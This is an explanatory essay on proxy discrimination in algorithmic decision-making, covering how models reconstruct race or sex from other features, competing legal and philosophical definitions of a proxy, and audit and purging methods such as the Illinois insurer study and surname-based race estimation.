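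Checking for a biased label has also become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests the AEquity method on the same three kinds of label and reports that records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased one. But hospitals still have to run such checks, and Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, warns that they are adopting AI faster than building the governance needed to detect inequity.

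### Building a proxy from many features

Real models have many features, and the formula extends to them. Suppose a prediction of who belongs to group A, using all of a model's features, gives them the weights δ₁, δ₂ and so on. If the cost model adds up weighted features, then leaving out race adds γδ₁ to the weight of the first feature, γδ₂ to the weight of the second, and so on. Together, these additions change each person's predicted cost by γ times the best guess, from those features, at whether that person belongs to group A. The insurer's prices are therefore the same as if the model contained a column for estimated race, although nobody created one.

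To see how this grows, suppose the insurer records several habits, each shared, like red cars, by 60% of group A and 20% of group B. Suppose also that none of the habits affects costs and that, within each group, people with one habit are no more or less likely to have another. The groups still cost 160 and 100.

| Habits recorded | Surcharge for each habit | Average price, group A | Average price, group B |
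|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 135.0 | 125.0 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 138.6 | 121.4 |
| 9 | 10.7 | 149.3 | 110.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 150.0 | 110.0 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 158.6 | 101.4 |

With 100 habits, the insurer charges the two groups almost exactly what it would charge if it used race openly. But no single habit adds more than about 1% to the average price, so checking the surcharges one at a time would reveal little to worry about. Real habits overlap, so the gap between the groups would grow more slowly than in this example as the insurer adds habits.

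Models that combine features in more complicated ways can build a proxy from features that don't predict group membership separately. Suppose each of the two cities divided by a river is half group A and half group B. In the first city, 90% of group A and 10% of group B live north of the river, and in the second city the pattern is reversed. Across both cities, half of each group lives in the north, so neither the city nor the side of the river predicts group membership by itself. A model that only adds up weights would ignore both. A decision tree, which sorts people by one feature at a time, could split them by city and then by side of the river. It would charge 154 in the northern half of the first city and 106 in the southern half, and the opposite in the second. Group A would pay 149.2 on average and group B 110.8.

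In a tree this small, a person could find the two questions and see their combined effect. Johnson thinks large neural networks are less likely to contain anything close to an explicit rule about a group, or even a category that matches the group. Someone who inspects such a network for a rule about race may therefore find nothing, even if its outputs differ by race.

### Why deleting one feature shifts weight to the others

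If the insurer with ten recorded habits deletes the red-car variable and retrains the model, the surcharge for each of the other nine habits rises from 10 to 10.7, and the gap between the groups' average prices falls only from 40 to 38.6. If the insurer also recorded something that always goes with a red car, such as a bottle of red touch-up paint, the deletion would change nobody's price.

Retraining causes the weights to shift. If the insurer stopped charging for red cars and left the other surcharges alone, the gap would fall to 36, but its prices would be too low on average to cover its costs. Retraining corrects this and moves some of colour's weight to the remaining habits.

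The substitute may have no obvious connection to the feature it replaces. Johnson returns to the program that uses people's age to predict whether they are good with computers, and replaces age with trust in Fox News, an American television channel whose median viewer was 65. The program no longer uses age, but it still tends to label older people as bad with computers.

The US Parole Commission dropped employment, education and family characteristics from its risk score because they were "heavily correlated with race", but kept prior convictions and imprisonment, according to Yang and Dobbie. They argue that criminal history is almost certainly correlated with race as well. If so, it could take on some of the weight of the deleted features, although Yang and Dobbie did not measure whether this happened in the parole score.

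### Amazon's CV-screening tool

The best-known story about substitution comes from Amazon and concerns sex rather than race. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the work, describes a team that started building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs. The CVs covered ten years, and most came from men.

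By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but Dastin's sources said the programs might still sort candidates in other ways that could prove discriminatory.

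The models gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants shared, such as the ability to code in particular languages. According to one source, they favoured candidates who described their work with verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Few people would think to delete such words from a CV, and there could be many more like them among the models' 50,000 terms.

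Dastin doesn't compare the models before and after the edit, so it is unclear whether the preference for these verbs grew once "women's" stopped affecting the scores or was already there. The report also doesn't specify what outcome the models predicted. The models might have scored women lower because the sample contained few women, because past hiring decisions had favoured men, or both.

Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people, and their results were close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

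## Which connections make a feature a proxy?

Most people would call attendance at a women's college a proxy for sex in Amazon's CV-screening case. The verb "executed" is harder to classify because many women also use it. Tschantz compared the definitions that lawyers and computer scientists had proposed by 2022 and found that they draw on seven relationships between a feature, a protected attribute and a model's output. The table applies these relationships to a lender that scores applicants by ZIP code.

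| Relationship | What it means for the lender |
|---|---|
| Capacity | ZIP codes predict applicants' race |
| Proxy use | ZIP codes affect the scores |
| Target unused | The model does not use race itself |
| Bottom-line impact | Scores differ by race |
| Consequential use | Scores differ by race because the model uses ZIP codes |
| Substitution | The model uses ZIP codes because it cannot use race |
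| Capacity-induced use | The model uses ZIP codes because they predict race |

Tschantz calls the last three "second-order relationships" because each consists of one relationship bringing about another. It isn't enough for both to be present. For example, a lender's scores might depend on ZIP codes and also differ by race, but if the whole difference came from applicants' employment records, the use of ZIP codes would not be consequential.

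Substitution and capacity-induced use usually occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose a lender's model has to reach a certain accuracy, and could do so with either race or an expensive credit check that reveals nothing about race. If the law forbids the use of race, the lender will pay for the credit check as a substitute. Capacity-induced use can occur alone because some training methods put weight on every feature that helps to predict the outcome. A model built with one of these would use ZIP codes for their link with race even if it had race as well.

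Tschantz does not think any combination of the seven is clearly both necessary and sufficient. The more of them hold, and the more strongly, the stronger the case for calling something proxy discrimination. Others require fewer. For example, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) proposes a two-step test for direct discrimination by algorithms, in which the steps are capacity and use.

### Why capacity is not enough

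Some writers require only capacity. Tschantz quotes Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, calling ZIP code a proxy for race "in our segregated society". O'Neil then asks how anyone is to choose features when race has so many proxies. Almost any interesting fact about people correlates at least weakly with race, so an auditor who went "proxy fishing", as Tschantz puts it, could call nearly every feature in a model a proxy.

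Requiring a minimum correlation would still count some features as proxies when they don't seem to be. A genetic test for sickle cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease, detects a gene variant that is more common in some racial groups than in others. The test result therefore predicts race to some extent, but a model that uses it to predict the disease does so because the variant causes the disease. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race here, however strong the correlation.

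Kraemer and colleagues, whose definition Tschantz discusses, avoid this result by requiring the protected attribute to predict the outcome better than the feature does. Race predicts sickle cell anaemia less well than the test does, so the test is not a proxy. Under this definition, a feature can be a proxy in a model that predicts one outcome but not in a model that predicts another. Sharma treats this as a fault in a definition, because it makes the classification depend on one prediction task and ignores how closely the feature tracks the group overall. A lender that wants to screen its features once and then use them in many models would probably agree. But such a screen would flag the sickle cell test even in a clinic that uses it to detect the disease.

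Capacity also depends on what people know. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines proxies relative to background knowledge, such as known relationships between features, and proves that there can be no proxy if this knowledge does not mention the protected attribute. However, an employer might reject applicants for a trait that it wrongly thinks is common in one racial group. Many people would want to forbid using the trait, even though it has no capacity to predict race. Tschantz considers measuring capacity by what people believe instead, but then "bigots get to think proxies into existence".

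### Usefulness that comes from the link

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms members of a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so. For example, a bank that wants to avoid Black customers finds a postcode useful because of who lives there. An insurer with no such wish may still profit from a feature because it reveals something the law forbids insurers to ask.

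Their main example is a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, gene variants that greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to come from affected families, which is presumably why their premiums are higher. If the insurer could control for people's genes, membership would probably no longer predict claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic predisposition.

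Membership also predicts race, since the group concerns African Americans. But Prince and Schwarcz do not think it is a proxy for race. Membership would predict claims just as well among applicants of the same race, assuming that facts such as income and access to health care explain any racial differences in life expectancy. Black applicants do face an extra cost, but that is not why membership is useful. This is the best argument for their definition, because capacity alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Their definition also implies, as seems natural, that the sickle cell test is not a proxy for race, because it predicts the disease equally well among people of the same race.

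Hellman reads the definition more strictly, counting a feature as a proxy only if its link with the protected attribute is the only reason it predicts the outcome. In the simple model, a feature's weight is β + γδ, where β is the difference the feature makes among people of the same group and γδ is the proxy effect. Hellman's reading requires β to be zero, while the phrase "at least in part" requires only that γδ be nonzero.

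ZIP codes may count as a proxy for race on one reading but not the other. They help predict repayment even among borrowers of the same race, because they also reflect income and wealth. Hellman concludes that they are not a proxy for race on Prince and Schwarcz's account, and counts this against the account. The original wording avoids this objection, since part of a ZIP code's usefulness could still come from race. But under that wording, nearly every feature that correlates with race becomes a proxy to some small degree, because few have a proxy effect of exactly zero.

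Prince and Schwarcz also require the protected attribute to carry information that permitted data can't capture more directly. If a lender recorded income and wealth, and these explained the whole racial difference in repayment, ZIP codes would no longer be a proxy for race in its model, even though they would still predict race as well as before.

Controlling for the protected attribute also can't always show which of two variables is the proxy. Tschantz considers two features that always take the same value and predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a common method, gives a weight of 1 to either feature when it is used alone and 0.5 to each when both are used. An auditor could therefore find that either feature is a proxy for the other, depending on which one they started with, and only knowledge of the subject can settle which it is.

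### Association, influence and causal descent

Computer scientists have looked for definitions they can check against a model's code or a causal diagram. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) require a proxy to be strongly associated with the protected attribute and to have a causal influence on the model's output. A feature has influence if changing only that feature can change the output.

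Datta and colleagues describe a bank that serves two mostly white ZIP codes and two mostly Black ones. If the bank lends only to people in the white ZIP codes, it is using a proxy for race. If it lends to people in one white and one Black ZIP code, it is not using a proxy, even though it could work out applicants' race from its data. In a third version, the bank favours the white ZIP codes but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably refuse. The offers are then uncorrelated with race, so statistics on who received one would not reveal the proxy. But one step in the program still sorts people by whether they live in a white or a Black ZIP code, and this step affects the result. Datta and colleagues count this as proxy use, and the main attraction of their approach is that it can catch such cases.

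Datta and colleagues require that a proxy predict the protected attribute and that the attribute predict the proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women. The room someone uses is a proxy for sex, but their locker number is not, because it reveals their sex but can't be guessed from it. Datta and colleagues require prediction in both directions for a practical reason. With enough features, a model's inputs taken together will predict almost any protected attribute, so a ban based on one-way prediction would rule out most machine learning.

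Their definition applies regardless of why the feature predicts the outcome. If an app used a gym member's changing room to predict their preferred pickup exit, it would count as using a proxy for sex, though the link to sex seems irrelevant. Datta and colleagues accept that some proxy use is harmless or justified. Their method finds candidates, and they leave it to people to decide which uses are wrong. US law, for example, does not treat hairstyle as a proxy for race even where the correlation is high.

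Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a causal definition in the same year. As Tschantz reports it, a proxy is a causal descendant of the protected attribute that someone chooses to label as a proxy. For example, a person's race affects where they live, so their ZIP code is a causal descendant of their race. The definition fits the common idea that a ZIP code reveals race because race helped determine it, and it does not depend on how strong the correlation is in a particular dataset.

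But a feature can stand in for an attribute that did not cause it. In Tschantz's example, an employer wants to avoid people with expensive health problems, so it asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health makes people both willing to gather carts and cheap to insure. Willingness and low health costs do not cause each other, so willingness is not a descendant of low health costs, but it is still an obvious proxy for them.

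The causal approach also requires knowledge of what causes what. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, describes two causal diagrams that would generate exactly the same data but lead to different judgements about fairness, so collecting more records can't settle a disagreement over which is right. Kilbertus adds that it is unclear what it means for race to cause something, since the cause is often how other people perceive a person's race.

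Kilbertus and colleagues look at a proxy's total effect on the score, which includes its effects through other features. Suppose a proxy raises someone's score by one point but also changes another feature in a way that lowers the score by one point. The total effect is zero, so they would not call this proxy discrimination. Datta and colleagues hold the other feature fixed, so they would find that the proxy influences the score.

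### A history of discrimination, or an intention

Unlike these definitions, the one the philosopher Johnson gives in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025) is based on injustice. As Hellman reports it, a feature is a proxy for a protected group when a decision-maker who uses it picks out certain people because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against that group. For example, if past discrimination explains why Black borrowers live in certain ZIP codes, then a lender that rejects people from those ZIP codes is acting on the results of that discrimination, whatever the lender intends.

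Johnson holds that a feature can be a proxy for a group without currently correlating with it, and calls the focus on correlation "a red herring". Suppose a bank still relies on an old map that marks a neighbourhood as risky because Black families once lived there, but the neighbourhood now has the same racial mix as the rest of the city. A statistical test would not identify the map as a proxy for race, but Johnson's view can explain why it still seems to be about race.

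The account is less convincing where there is no such history. Hellman points out that people with a genetic disease, and their families and friends, would probably form support groups even in a society that had never discriminated against them. Charging the groups' members more for life insurance still looks like a way of charging for their genes.

On the intentional account, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it because of its link with the protected attribute. The US Supreme Court took this view of a hiring preference for veterans in 1979, when nearly all veterans were men. On this account, a degree requirement is a proxy if an employer adopts it to keep out Black applicants, but not if the employer adopts it because the job needs a degree. Both employers would reject the same people, so statistics about the applicants cannot show which requirement is a proxy. Hellman objects that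 this account would leave almost no proxies in machine learning, because training selects features without anyone intending the result.

### Four cases

The accounts disagree about whether the same features are proxies. In the table, the Facebook group is a support group for people with a particular genetic disease, from Hellman's simpler version of the example. The ZIP codes are used by a lender's model that was not given anyone's race. The red car comes from Kusner and colleagues' example, in which aggressive drivers and members of one racial group both prefer red cars.

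| Feature and attribute | Usefulness from the link | Association and influence | Causal descent | Historical | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook group, genetic mutation | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Probably not | No |
| ZIP code, race | In part | To a degree | Yes | Yes | No |
| Women's college, sex | Probably | Weakly | Yes | Probably | No |
| Red car, race | No | To a degree | Yes | No | No |

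Under Datta and colleagues' test, the women's college is a weak proxy for sex because the test considers how well each predicts the other. A Wellesley graduate is almost certainly a woman, but very few women are Wellesley graduates. The Facebook group is also a weak proxy, since most people with the mutation will not have joined. If a hiring model marks the college down because past employers preferred men, the college is useful to the model because of its link with sex. A historical account can point out that women's colleges developed when many other colleges refused women.

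Causal descent is the only criterion met in every case, partly because it requires so little. Race and sex influence where people study, what they earn and how others treat them, so many features descend from them. Which of these features count as proxies then depends mostly on which ones someone chooses to label that way.

The red car is the most surprising case, because colour is *more* useful to an insurer that knows its customers' race. Suppose two groups each have 500 aggressive drivers, who cost the insurer 200 a year, and 500 calm drivers, who cost 100. In group A, 90% of the aggressive drivers and 50% of the calm ones have red cars. In group B, the figures are 60% and 20%. Drivers of red cars then cost 48 more than other drivers within group A and 42 more within group B, but only 40 more when the insurer pools the groups. Colour predicts temperament less well in the pooled data because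 it also varies with race. On Prince and Schwarcz's account, colour is therefore not a proxy for race.

Yet the groups cost the same to insure, and a blind insurer would charge group A an average of 156 and group B an average of 144. Prince and Schwarcz could reply that this is ordinary disparate impact, which they treat as separate from proxy discrimination. That reply is consistent, but it means a feature can harm a group unfairly without being a proxy for it. If group A instead cost more because its members lived beside busy roads, and colour had nothing to do with driving, colour would be useful only because of its link with the group, which would make it a proxy even on Hellman's strict reading.

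The definitions also differ on whether a feature that helps a disadvantaged group can be a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz require disproportionate harm to a protected group, so their definition excludes such a feature unless the harm to everyone else counts. The other accounts do not distinguish help from harm. On the intentional account, for example, a college uses a proxy whether it favours or rejects applicants because they are likely to be Black.

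### What the word is for

Hellman thinks test cases cannot show which of these accounts is correct, because "proxy" has more than one legitimate meaning. In its three descriptive senses, a proxy for race is a feature with a statistical, historical or intentional connection to race. All three are ordinary uses of the word, and Hellman sees no way to single out one as correct. In its normative sense, calling a feature a proxy for race means that people should treat its use as they would treat the use of race.

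Johnson sets out to describe what a proxy is, but uses whether a case feels "morally dubious" as a sign that the feature has a meaningful connection to the protected group. Hellman suspects that our reactions to the cases concern the normative sense of "proxy". She replies that Johnson's method may identify when a feature *should* be treated like race, rather than what the feature represents.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* similarly argues, from court cases, that no formal property makes a variable a racial proxy. The US Supreme Court held that a Hawaiian rule limiting certain elections to descendants of the islands' inhabitants in 1778 used ancestry as a proxy for race, and that the imperfect overlap between the two did not matter. But Justice Clarence Thomas later argued that laws to help "freedmen" after the Civil War were race-neutral, because not all Black Americans had been slaves.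 The article argues that judges who present a variable as obviously a proxy, or obviously not one, are making a political choice.

Using a normative proxy, in Hellman's sense, requires the same strong justification as using the protected attribute itself. A decision-maker can sometimes give that justification, so using such a proxy isn't necessarily wrong.

Whether something should be treated as a proxy depends on the activity. Hellman imagines a club that lets absent members vote by proxy. If a member chooses someone to vote for her, that person is her proxy, whether or not their opinions are correlated. If the rules instead let the club's president choose the person, and the member has no say over the vote, that person is her proxy under the rules but arguably should not be, because voting is supposed to express a member's own choice. Deciding what should count as a proxy for race would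 similarly require knowing what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others.

People disagree about what discrimination is. Suppose Jack is choosing between Jane, who is white, and Jamal, who is Black. Jack sincerely rejects race as a consideration, but he unconsciously rates Jamal's qualifications lower because Jamal is Black, and hires Jane. On what the philosopher Lily Hu calls the reasons view, Jack has not discriminated by race, because he did not take race to be a reason for his decision. On the causes view he has, because Jamal's race caused the decision.

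A model has no reasons of its own in this sense, so on the reasons view it can use a normative proxy only if a person told it to or if some of its workings are enough like acting for a reason. Hellman leaves open the second possibility. The causes view is compatible with the statistical, historical and intentional accounts, and excludes only features with no causal connection to the protected attribute.

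Hellman accepts the causes view. She also thinks the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. A feature is then a normative proxy if its use expresses much the same thing as the use of the protected attribute. Rejecting Wellesley graduates expresses much the same as rejecting women, so attendance is a normative proxy for sex. ZIP codes in lending are a closer case, but plausibly qualify, because people associate them with redlining. Past discrimination matters here only through what people now take the practice to mean, which distinguishes Hellman's view from Johnson's. (She does not think a preference for first-generation college students qualifies.)

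This test is awkward for machine learning because few people would think that a preference for the word "executed" insults women, or that a surcharge for red paint insults a racial group. A model that spread its weight over a hundred such features could treat two groups almost as if it had used race openly, without using any feature that demeans anyone. Hellman could perhaps reply that the combination of features expresses something even though its parts do not, but it is hard to see what it would express if nobody knows it exists.

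Prince and Schwarcz instead argue that laws against using predictive traits, such as genes, aim to prevent certain outcomes for protected groups, and that how the outcomes come about is secondary. Other aims they mention are spreading risk across society and not discouraging valuable behaviour. On that view, the hundred features are as objectionable as the trait they replace. The Facebook group is also an easy case, since people who expect to pay more for insurance may avoid a support group that would help them.

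### Features that partly make up race

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* questions an assumption that all these accounts share, that race is separate from its proxies. Its example is the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who sought US citizenship when the law admitted only "free white persons" and people of African origin. An Oregon court ruled in 1920 that he could become a citizen, and the federal government appealed. The appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Punjab, was white, and the Supreme Court ruled that he was not. The judges used caste, ancestry and birthplace to decide what Thind's race was, rather than starting from his race and looking for features that correlated with it.

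The article concludes that many so-called proxies are "historically constitutive of race itself". If so, a programmer who tries to separate race from features like ancestry or neighbourhood is working with a race column that officials originally filled in using such features.

Hu makes a related claim about algorithms. On her "thick constructivist" account, which Hellman quotes, some of the correlations that machine learning finds with being Black are among the social facts that make someone Black, rather than facts about a group that exists independently of them. On this view, a model that uses such a feature is using part of race. Hu argues that we must settle what race is before we can say whether an algorithm discriminates by race or only by something correlated with it.

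Hellman replies that the answer will often make no practical difference. For example, an employer who refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair has to meet the same standard of justification whether wheelchair use is an aspect of disability or a normative proxy for it.

The reply works only where both descriptions lead to the same treatment, and Hellman concedes that they sometimes won't. Suppose a thick account of race included living in a poor, segregated neighbourhood. A lender that marked down applicants from those neighbourhoods would then be using race directly. Hellman would consider this equivalent to using race only if the practice expressed much the same thing as rejecting people for their race, and she regards even ZIP codes as a close case.

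## How can a proxy effect be detected and removed?

An auditor can look for proxies in the features, in the weights a model gives them, or in how the model combines them. These checks all require data on people's race, which many firms don't have.

### Predicting race from the features

One check is to train a model to predict race from the features and see how well it does, as in the studies of purchases and X-rays. With enough features, the model will nearly always predict race well, so auditors usually check one feature at a time. A single measure such as AUC can miss a feature that reveals race for only a few people.

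Sharma proposes a screen for such features. The auditor divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten equal-sized income bands, and works out what share of the people in each region belong to the group. The feature fails if the largest share reaches the threshold

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population. B is a number the auditor chooses, and it sets how many times more common a value must be inside the group than outside it. For a group that makes up 20% of the population and a B of 19, the threshold is 83%.

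Sharma tried the screen on invented data in which group members clustered within one part of a feature's range. At the strongest setting, the largest share was 91%, so the feature failed the screen. But its AUC of 0.52 and its correlation of 0.02 with the group would have made it look harmless. In a well-known extract of US census data, the screen flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male, and birth in China, India or Vietnam as a proxy for being Asian or a Pacific Islander. Birth in the United States ranked above all three on mutual information, a common measure of association.

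The screen tests features separately, so it would miss combinations such as the city and the side of the river. It also measures proxy capacity, not proxy use. Some features that lenders and regulators accept, such as credit scores, differ clearly between groups. Sharma suggests using accepted features as reference points when choosing B. This is practical, but it makes current practice the standard for judging new features.

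### Comparing weights with and without race

A more direct method is to train the model twice, once without race and once with it, and compare the weights. In the red car example, where group A costs the insurer 60 more a year than group B, a model that has only car colour adds 25 for a red car. A model that also has group membership adds 60 for group A and nothing for a red car, so the proxy effect is the 25 that the first model added. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor built on this comparison in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011).

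The comparison becomes unreliable when features overlap. Suppose the insurer also records who owns red touch-up paint, and the owners of red cars all have some while nobody else does. A model without race could then put the whole surcharge of 25 on the car, or all of it on the paint, or half on each, and every customer's price would be the same. An auditor who checked only the car might find a fall of 25, 12.5 or nothing. With features that overlap heavily but not completely, small changes in the sample can move weight from one to another. It is safer to compare the two models' predictions for the same people, because these don't depend on how the weight is split. (The model with race has to ignore each person's own race when it makes its predictions, in a way explained below.)

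Some developers have instead checked whether race makes a model more accurate. Yang and Dobbie describe a tool that predicts violence by psychiatric patients. Its developers left race out and reported that accuracy hardly changed. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave a similar finding as one reason for omitting race from a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

This finding could mean that people with the same features have the same outcomes whatever their race, in which case there is no proxy effect. It could also mean that the features already predict race so well that a race column adds nothing. The insurer that recorded a hundred habits would gain almost nothing from adding race, even though the whole gap between its two groups' prices is a proxy effect.

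### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Colorado and New York now expect insurers to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate, and auditors often have only the prices to work with. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, found a mistake in the usual way of comparing weights between two models in such an audit. The auditor fits both models to the same prices, so their estimates tend to err in the same direction. The standard formula treats the estimates as independent, which makes the difference between them look far less certain than it is.

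Huang and Hooker tried both formulas on quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected across 923 ZIP codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. They estimated how steeply each insurer's prices rose with the average cost of claims in a ZIP code. They then added a marker for the 104 ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white, and checked whether the estimate changed.

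The change was statistically significant for none of the 34 insurers under the standard formula and for all of them under the corrected one. At Farmers Automobile, for example, the estimate changed by 22%. Significance required a test statistic of 1.645, and the statistic for that change was 1.07 under the standard formula and 12.59 under the corrected one. The change was larger than 10% at 16 insurers, which Huang and Hooker classed as proxy discriminators using a threshold they chose themselves.

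They also compared prices directly, adjusting for claims costs and for whether a ZIP code was in Chicago. Every insurer charged more in the mostly non-white ZIP codes, by between $34 and $158 a year. To pass this test, an insurer had to show that the gap was at most 5% of the average price, or $18.51. An ordinary significance test would let an insurer pass whenever there was too little data to prove a gap.

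These figures don't settle whether any insurer discriminated. They cover one kind of driver and compare prices from 2017 with average claims data from 2012 to 2014. An insurer's own records might justify some of the differences.

Even with a better formula, an auditor who has all of a model's inputs but only its prices can't detect proxies by adding group membership, because the weights won't change however much the model relies on proxies. The insurer in the red car example charges exactly 120, plus 25 for a red car. An auditor who compares its prices by colour will find a surcharge of 25 with or without group membership, because colour alone determines the price. The surcharge falls to zero only if the auditor uses what customers cost the insurer in place of what they paid. The Illinois results show that prices follow the racial make-up of ZIP codes in ways that average claims costs do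 not explain. A proxy could cause this, and so could a real risk that the audit left out.

### Searching inside a model

Datta and colleagues define proxy use by association and influence, and they also built a program that searches for it. The program breaks a model into components, such as the branches of a decision tree. It measures how closely each component's value tracks the protected attribute, and how often the final decision changes when the component is given a randomly chosen value. It reports the components that score highly on both. If a person judges the use of one of these components to be wrong, the program can replace it with a constant.

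This search can find the proxy in the two cities because the model's tree combines the city with the side of the river, and this combination both predicts group membership and determines the price.

A model that adds up weighted features has no obvious branches to examine. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Samuel Yeom, Anupam Datta and Matt Fredrikson (2018) define a component of such a model as any sum that includes some portion of each feature's contribution. There are infinitely many such sums, but they showed that a standard optimisation method can search them efficiently. For the insurer with a hundred habits, the search could find the sum of the hundred surcharges, which tracks group membership almost perfectly. An auditor can also exempt a feature that the business has a good reason to use.

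To search a model for components that act as proxies, an auditor needs access to the model itself, which outsiders rarely have. The auditor must also decide how much association with race and how much influence on the model's output is too much. The search doesn't show why a component is useful. It would flag one that tracked race closely even if it predicted the outcome equally well among people of the same race.

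### When nobody has recorded race

US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, except on mortgage applications. Regulators and lenders therefore estimate race, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses surnames and addresses. Regulators relied on such estimates in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank. Republican staff in Congress later called the approach "junk science".

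The method begins with census figures for how people with a given surname describe their race. It then adjusts them for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that one in 10,000 Black people lives in a particular area, compared with one in 40,000 white people. Multiplying the two figures for each race gives 0.4 / 10,000 and 0.6 / 40,000, a ratio of 8 to 3, so a resident with this surname has a 73% chance of being Black. A newer version of the method also uses first names. The calculation assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

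In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested the newer version on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where voters report their own race when they register. They assigned each voter the race that the method estimated was most likely. Of the people labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black and 22% as white. The method labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and most of the rest as white.

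They then matched each voter to the average car insurance quote for someone of that age and sex in the same ZIP code, and estimated the gap in quotes between Black and white voters in three ways.

| How the gap was estimated | Black voters' extra cost per month |
|---|---|
| Race as voters reported it | $2.66 |
| Estimated race, counting only the effect of mixing the groups | $1.71 |
| Estimated race, as an auditor would use it | $3.42 |

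Mixing shrinks the measured gap because many of the people labelled Black are white and pay less, while many of those labelled white are Black and pay more. If this were the only problem, an audit would miss about a third of the disparity.

But the errors also depend on where people live. The method is more likely to label a Black voter white in a mostly white area, and a white voter Black in a mostly Black area. The labels therefore partly record the neighbourhood, and insurers set prices by neighbourhood. In these data, this effect more than cancelled the shrinkage, making the estimated gap 29% larger than the real one. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the estimated gaps were smaller than the real ones.

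Xin and colleagues chose a hard case, because the quotes differed only by ZIP code, age and sex, and the method uses addresses to estimate race. The errors might matter less if prices depended less on location. Their results still show that an audit using estimated race can understate or exaggerate a disparity, and an auditor without the true labels can't tell which. Xin and colleagues warn that such an audit can also suggest unfairness where there is none. Sharma gives a related warning about screening features. An auditor who estimates race from addresses can't use those estimates to test whether ZIP code is a proxy for race.

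### Purging the effect of race

Deleting every feature correlated with race would remove all proxy effects but often leave no features to predict with. Purging keeps the features and removes only the part of their weight that comes from race. Yang and Dobbie call this "colorblinding" the inputs, and follow a method from Pope and Sydnor.

The first step is to fit the earlier equation, Y = a + βP + γA + error, with race included. This gives the feature P its weight β without the proxy effect. The second step is to make predictions for everyone with the same value of A, the marker for group membership. This value is usually the group's share of the population, written Ā:

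prediction = a + βP + γĀ

Two people with the same features then get the same prediction whatever their race. The average prediction still matches the average outcome, so an insurer would take in enough to cover its costs.

For the insurer, a is 100, β is 0 and γ is 60, and half its customers are in group A. The purged price is 100 + 60 × 0.5 = 130, with no surcharge for a red car.

| Customers | Price with race used openly | Blind price | Purged price |
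|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, red car | 160 | 145 | 130 |
| Group A, other car | 160 | 120 | 130 |
| Group B, red car | 100 | 145 | 130 |
| Group B, other car | 100 | 120 | 130 |

Group A's average price falls from 135 to 130 and group B's rises from 125 to 130. But the 400 people in group A whose cars are not red pay 10 more than before, and the 200 people in group B with red cars pay 15 less.

Mathias Lindholm and three fellow actuarial researchers proposed a more general version in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (2022), which also works for models that do more than add up weights. The insurer first estimates the cost of a customer with given features separately for each group, and then averages the estimates:

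price for features x = Σ P(group) × expected cost(x, group)

A blind model also averages over the groups, but it weights each group by how likely someone with those features is to belong to it. Three quarters of red car owners belong to group A, so the blind price for a red car is 0.75 × 160 + 0.25 × 100 = 145. The purged price uses each group's share of all customers, so it is 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 100 = 130. Purging therefore stops the model from using a customer's car as a proxy for their group.

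In the general version, the prices may no longer add up to the insurer's costs. Suppose that red car owners in group A cost 180 and the group's other members cost 130, while everyone in group B costs 100. The purged prices are 140 for a red car and 115 for any other. The 2,000 customers cost 260,000 but pay only 250,000 at these prices, so the insurer would have to raise all its prices by 4%.

Removing proxy effects from a cost model also doesn't guarantee that customers' prices will be free of them. Insurers often adjust prices according to how likely customers are to shop around, and Huang and Hooker point out that this can bring those effects back.

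### Defendants awaiting trial in New York

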